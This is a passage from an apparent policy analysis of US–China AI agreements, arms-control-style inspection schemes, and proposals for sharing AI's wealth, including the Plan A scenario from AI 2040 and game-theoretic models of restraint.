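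Governments know far more about each other than students in a laboratory do, so a label should influence them less. It could still influence voters. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79% of American adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% also wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Most Americans evidently want both the lead and the rules, at least when they aren't asked to choose between them. The second question was about domestic rules, so the answers are weak evidence of whether Americans would support a treaty with China.

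### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026 the two governments had made three modest agreements on AI.

| Date and place | What they agreed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting serious incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
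| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans will take part in any major military decision that uses AI | What the other safeguards are, and how either side could check |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in a television interview after the meeting (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reporting channel has been compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but it isn't clear how serious an incident would have to be before either side used the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

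These measures limit how armies use AI but don't slow or inspect its development, so they aren't a restraint agreement. The governments also haven't agreed to share any of the wealth, although "benefits" are on the dialogue's agenda.

### Fear, trade or expected wealth?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent justified the dialogue as a way to guard against common risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

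The history of the nuclear statement supports this explanation. David Edelman recalls in the Brookings collection that some defence officials in each country had almost come to believe the other was about to let AI control nuclear weapons. Experts outside government helped keep talks going while official contact was minimal. Biden and Xi reached their agreement without a trade deal, while the United States was tightening its chip controls. Fear was apparently enough to produce a limited promise. By 2026, new models such as Anthropic's Mythos had also made the White House more worried about safety.

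Trade explains the timing of the 2026 agreements better. US Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiated the incident channel with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI talks within consultations on the economy and trade. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that at the same summit the two countries extended a tariff truce by two months and China promised to buy American coal. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. An AI channel that requires little of either side is easy to add to such a package.

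Expected wealth helps explain what the governments left out of their agreement, but little of what they put in it. When Trump and Xi announced the channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chips and computing power would have been the obvious things to bargain over if the two governments had been dividing future gains. Instead, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres.

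China hasn't put early gains first either. Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but Bessent said they had ordered few because China was building its own supply. A government interested only in quick growth would probably have bought more. China seems willing to give up some benefits now so that the United States can't cut it off later, as Copeland's theory of trade expectations would predict.

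American officials' speeches don't reliably show which motive matters most. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported on 9 September Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Less than two weeks later, Bessent was negotiating the incident channel. These positions are compatible because a government can fear both an accident and a rival's victory. A tough speech before a summit may also be a bargaining tactic.

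The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts still unfinished and the future of the truce undecided. If the trade talks fail but the AI channel survives, that will be evidence that fear of accidents can sustain the channel. If both collapse together, the channel probably depended on trade.

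## Can a promise to share the wealth hold an agreement together?

A government that promises to share its wealth from AI may be so far ahead of other countries when the time comes that nobody could make it pay. A rival that foresees this will put little trust in the promise, however large the sum. How much the rival can rely on the promise depends mostly on what it would receive in the meantime and what it could still do if the other side stopped paying.

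### What a state can offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms of benefit sharing that differ in how much independence they give the recipient.

| What changes hands | Examples | What the recipient can do | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Part of companies' profits or of tax revenue | Spend it, without any control over AI | It can stop paying |
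| Access to AI systems | Apps, or connections that let other software use a model | Use AI on the owner's terms | Yes, unless anyone can download the model |
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, data, skilled staff, training methods | Develop its own AI | It can switch off rented computing power, but it can't take back knowledge |

Some supporters of benefit sharing want faster growth in poorer countries, since nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. Others want those countries to be able to shape the technology themselves. The leading AI states also have strategic reasons to share. They can offer benefits to governments that follow safety standards or help enforce export controls, and win customers who might otherwise buy from a competitor.

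These motives lead states to want different deals. A state that wants loyal partners will prefer to sell access it can withdraw, while a country that wants independence will ask for chips and training methods. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. They also note that sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly anyway, in which case a government would give up little in return for it.

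Most proposals to share AI's wealth concern poorer countries, which could not soon challenge the United States in AI even with generous help. Sharing with a rival is harder because the forms of sharing that best protect it against a broken promise also do the most to strengthen a possible enemy. A country can receive a large part of AI's income and still have no say in which systems the leading states build. Sharing power with it would mean giving it a vote on how capable those systems may become, a way to shut them down, or enough computing power of its own to resist pressure.

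### When would a leader share its discoveries?

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a mathematical model to look for a way around this problem. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the idea resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries get access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange for restraint.

In the model, the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead of the laggard. In each period, a state that does research might make a discovery, which raises its income from then on, and might cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery beyond what the leader already knows might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, with a permanent gain for the state that makes it and a permanent loss for the other.

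Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, both race from then on.

The laggard gives up its chance of reaching the breakthrough first in return for free technology and fewer accidents. If it is just behind the leader, that chance is worth too much to give up. The leader gives up part of its advantage in ordinary AI, and in return it is sure to reach the breakthrough first. If it is far ahead, it would probably get there first anyway, so it has little reason to share.

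The table shows one of Stafford and Trager's cases. Research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Gains are given as multiples of the cost of one period of research.

| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Result |
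|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 | The laggard races |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Both keep the deal |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |

Greater wealth from ordinary AI makes this deal harder to keep. If each ordinary discovery is worth a third more, the deal fails whatever the gap between the leader and the laggard, because the leader loses more by sharing and the laggard gains more from its own research. The deal also fails at any gap if the stakes of the breakthrough and the value of ordinary discoveries both double, unless the cost of research and the harm from accidents double too.

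Raising only the stakes of the breakthrough can help an agreement hold, because a leader with a lot to lose by coming second has more reason to share in exchange for certainty. If the loss from coming second is only a quarter as large as in the table, the leader refuses to share, whatever the size of the gap.

Paying the laggard in money often fails where sharing technology works. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing just before that point. The leader foresees that too and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so the deal never begins. Sharing discoveries avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to rejoin the race. Money is most likely to fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is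 far off. In some other cases, money works and sharing technology doesn't. Giving the laggard access to a model it can use but not study would probably have the same weakness as money.

The deal can hold even if monitoring is poor. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may still decide that its chance of winning doesn't justify the expense and the risk of an accident. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals.

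The model's main limitation for the question of abundance is that the leader never shares the breakthrough itself. The model shows how ordinary AI might be used to secure restraint, but it gives no reason to expect the winner to share the much greater wealth that might follow a breakthrough. It also assumes that two governments can measure the gap in discoveries between them.

The model does give reason to doubt that a bigger lead makes agreement easier. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might gain a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028, and that this would help them engage with Chinese experts on AI safety. But a lead that large could also leave the United States with little reason to offer China anything.

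### Keeping the stronger side to its word

An agreement to divide future wealth can break down when one side learns that it is likely to win. In Forethought's example, the United States and China agree to take half each while their odds are even. If one of them, years later, puts its chance of taking everything above about 92%, it would prefer that gamble to an equal split and so would gain by breaking the deal. Sanctions and a bad reputation would hardly deter a state that expected to dominate everyone else.

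The first remedy Forethought suggests is for the two sides to grow in step and respond to small breaches before they become large. This works if each can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Cold War arms control treaties relied on similar conditions, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance.

Balanced growth is much harder to maintain when economies grow quickly. If one country grows by 3% a year and another by 2%, the first gains about 10% on the second in a decade. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as the Chinese one. To keep growth balanced, the faster-growing country would have to slow its own growth or help its rival catch up.

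The parties must also remain able to hurt each other. Forethought points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that neither superpower could attack without fear of retaliation. This conflicts with Drexler's hope that strong defences would let rivals live safely with unequal wealth, because nobody can punish a state for breaking a promise if nobody can harm it.

A second remedy is a shorter or narrower deal. Governments could divide only the resources they expect to use in the next twenty years and negotiate again later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its members didn't know what the continent's resources were worth. But whoever is stronger at the next negotiation can demand better terms, so both sides have a reason to race as the date approaches. A short deal also loses much of the insurance that made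 an early agreement attractive.

AI might enforce the terms. Each government could give an AI system the authority to retaliate against a breach, or even to damage its own country's assets if its leaders broke the deal. The other side would have to inspect that system and be sure nobody could alter it. Alternatively, the two countries could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to punish either of them. In the past, such a force would have been a target for capture. Forethought thinks jointly designed AI might resist capture, but governments would need to be far more confident that they can control AI than they are now.

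Rivals could also merge some functions until neither could easily manage without the other, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currency. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods could work, although leaders may find the most powerful ones too strange to trust.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a deal of this kind is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026. It describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten and Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, its main terms are:

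- **Chips.** The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and locate existing ones. The planners think they could find about 98.5% of them. Those chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect.
- **Research.** Companies publish how they train their most advanced systems, so firms in many countries can catch up.
- **Limits.** Both countries raise a ceiling on AI's abilities at the same rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and use it for safety research.
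- **Hostages.** Each side can destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. It might hold a switch that disables them, or the United States might build its centres in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.
- **Other countries.** They accept the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but have little real vote.

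Plan A still allows extraordinary growth despite its restraints. The US economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. World output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, according to a footnote that a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement. Each citizen's annual dividend rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

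If that forecast is right, governments could slow AI and still become richer than they have ever planned for. Astral Codex Ten argues that there would be enough to satisfy both people who want safety and people who want growth. But if a government accepts Moll and Imas's forecast of 4.5% annual growth, it would expect output to rise by only about 55% in ten years. It would then expect to have much less to share, and would have less reason to accept foreign inspectors.

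Under the hostage arrangement, each side has more to lose by breaking its promise as it builds more data centres, so future wealth helps secure the promise. This works best if both sides depend equally on their data centres. In an invented example, two economies each produce 100 units, but the first gets 90 of them from AI and the second gets 60. If they destroyed each other's data centres, the first would keep 10 units and the second 40. The second would be much poorer than before but four times as large as its rival, so its government might be tempted to start such an exchange if it cared most about relative power.

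Plan A's supporters don't expect the deal to last forever. Astral Codex Ten notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran broke down within a few years. Hidden chips could also give a cheater time to build a dangerous system, and cheaper training would eventually make secret projects harder to find. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the planners put the chance of the deal collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years at about 48%, or about 6% a year. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the planners see only a 5–20% chance that anything like Plan A will happen at all.

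### Inspection cannot settle who gets what

Friedman's main criticism is that fear of the same danger doesn't give two governments terms they can both accept. Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Inspectors can't make a state want the deal, even if they can find out whether it is keeping its promises.

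Forethought's model helps show when this criticism holds. If the two sides agree on the odds and dislike risk, some division is always better for both than a contest. But the United States might put its chance of winning at 80% while China puts its own at 70%. If each thinks the loser would still get a tenth of the total, the United States will demand at least 58% of the total and China at least 47%. No division can satisfy both, however good the inspections are. If each expects the loser to get almost nothing, their minimum demands fall to 16% and 6%, which leaves plenty of room to bargain.

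Expected wealth doesn't guarantee a deal, and inspections help only if there are terms both sides prefer to a race. Plan A lets China close the gap, which in Stafford and Trager's model would tempt it to race. The plan relies on monitoring and the threat of destruction to remove that temptation.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before one side starts destroying data centres. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a discovery in 2031 that Americans consider dangerous, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban it. The planners reply that even this would improve on the present situation, and that they would welcome a better procedure. They also concede that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, though the United States might then have more reason to.

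Secret projects create a further difficulty. In a comment on a post by the AI Futures Project, a reader quotes an estimate that a covert Chinese project in the scenario would have less than a 10% chance of success, and the conclusion that it would not be worth attempting. The reader answers that China could gain just by slowing the United States down. A secret project might then be worth trying even if it was unlikely to win.

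Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as limited inspections, shared tests for specific dangers and looser export controls that the United States could tighten again. Each side would lose less if the other cheated. But these steps would not divide the largest gains, so they might reduce the danger of accidents without removing the reason to race.

### Promises by companies

Companies could promise to share part of the wealth even if governments didn't. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *Windfall Clause*, a binding commitment by AI companies to give away a share of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large, for example more than 1% of the world's output. Companies would sign before any of them knew whether it would have to pay.

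A promise to share the wealth is cheap only while success seems unlikely. If a company sees a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion a year and promises to share a fifth of anything it earns above $1 trillion, the expected cost is $2 billion a year. If the chance rises to 30%, the expected cost rises to $60 billion. Expected abundance makes the promise more valuable to everyone else, but gives the company more reason not to sign or, if it has already signed, to look for a way out.

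A company's home government could also stop it from paying foreigners, or tax the profits first. Current proposals often keep the money at home. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies, according to CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend instead. That could spread income widely and ease resentment among countries with no AI companies. It would do less to reassure a rival government, which would still have no control over the systems that earned the money.

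### Giving both sides the same AI

Rivals could go further and share the most advanced models. Forethought mentions a 2025 proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for major powers to develop frontier AI jointly. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the reward for racing depends on the difference between coming first and coming second. If both countries received the same system at the same time, that difference would disappear and so would the reward.

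Sharing would have to include the final breakthrough. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that shared all its earlier discoveries but kept the last one would let its rival catch up just when the race mattered most. Even with equal models, two countries might not have equal power, because one with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies.

Sharing models would remove much of the need to trust a promise about future payments, since each side would already hold the technology that produced the wealth. But neither side could take back a model it had shared. If the system turned out to be dangerous, two governments could misuse it or lose control of it, and thieves would have two places to steal it from. Joint control of a single system would reduce those risks, but the two governments would have to agree on who could use it and for what.
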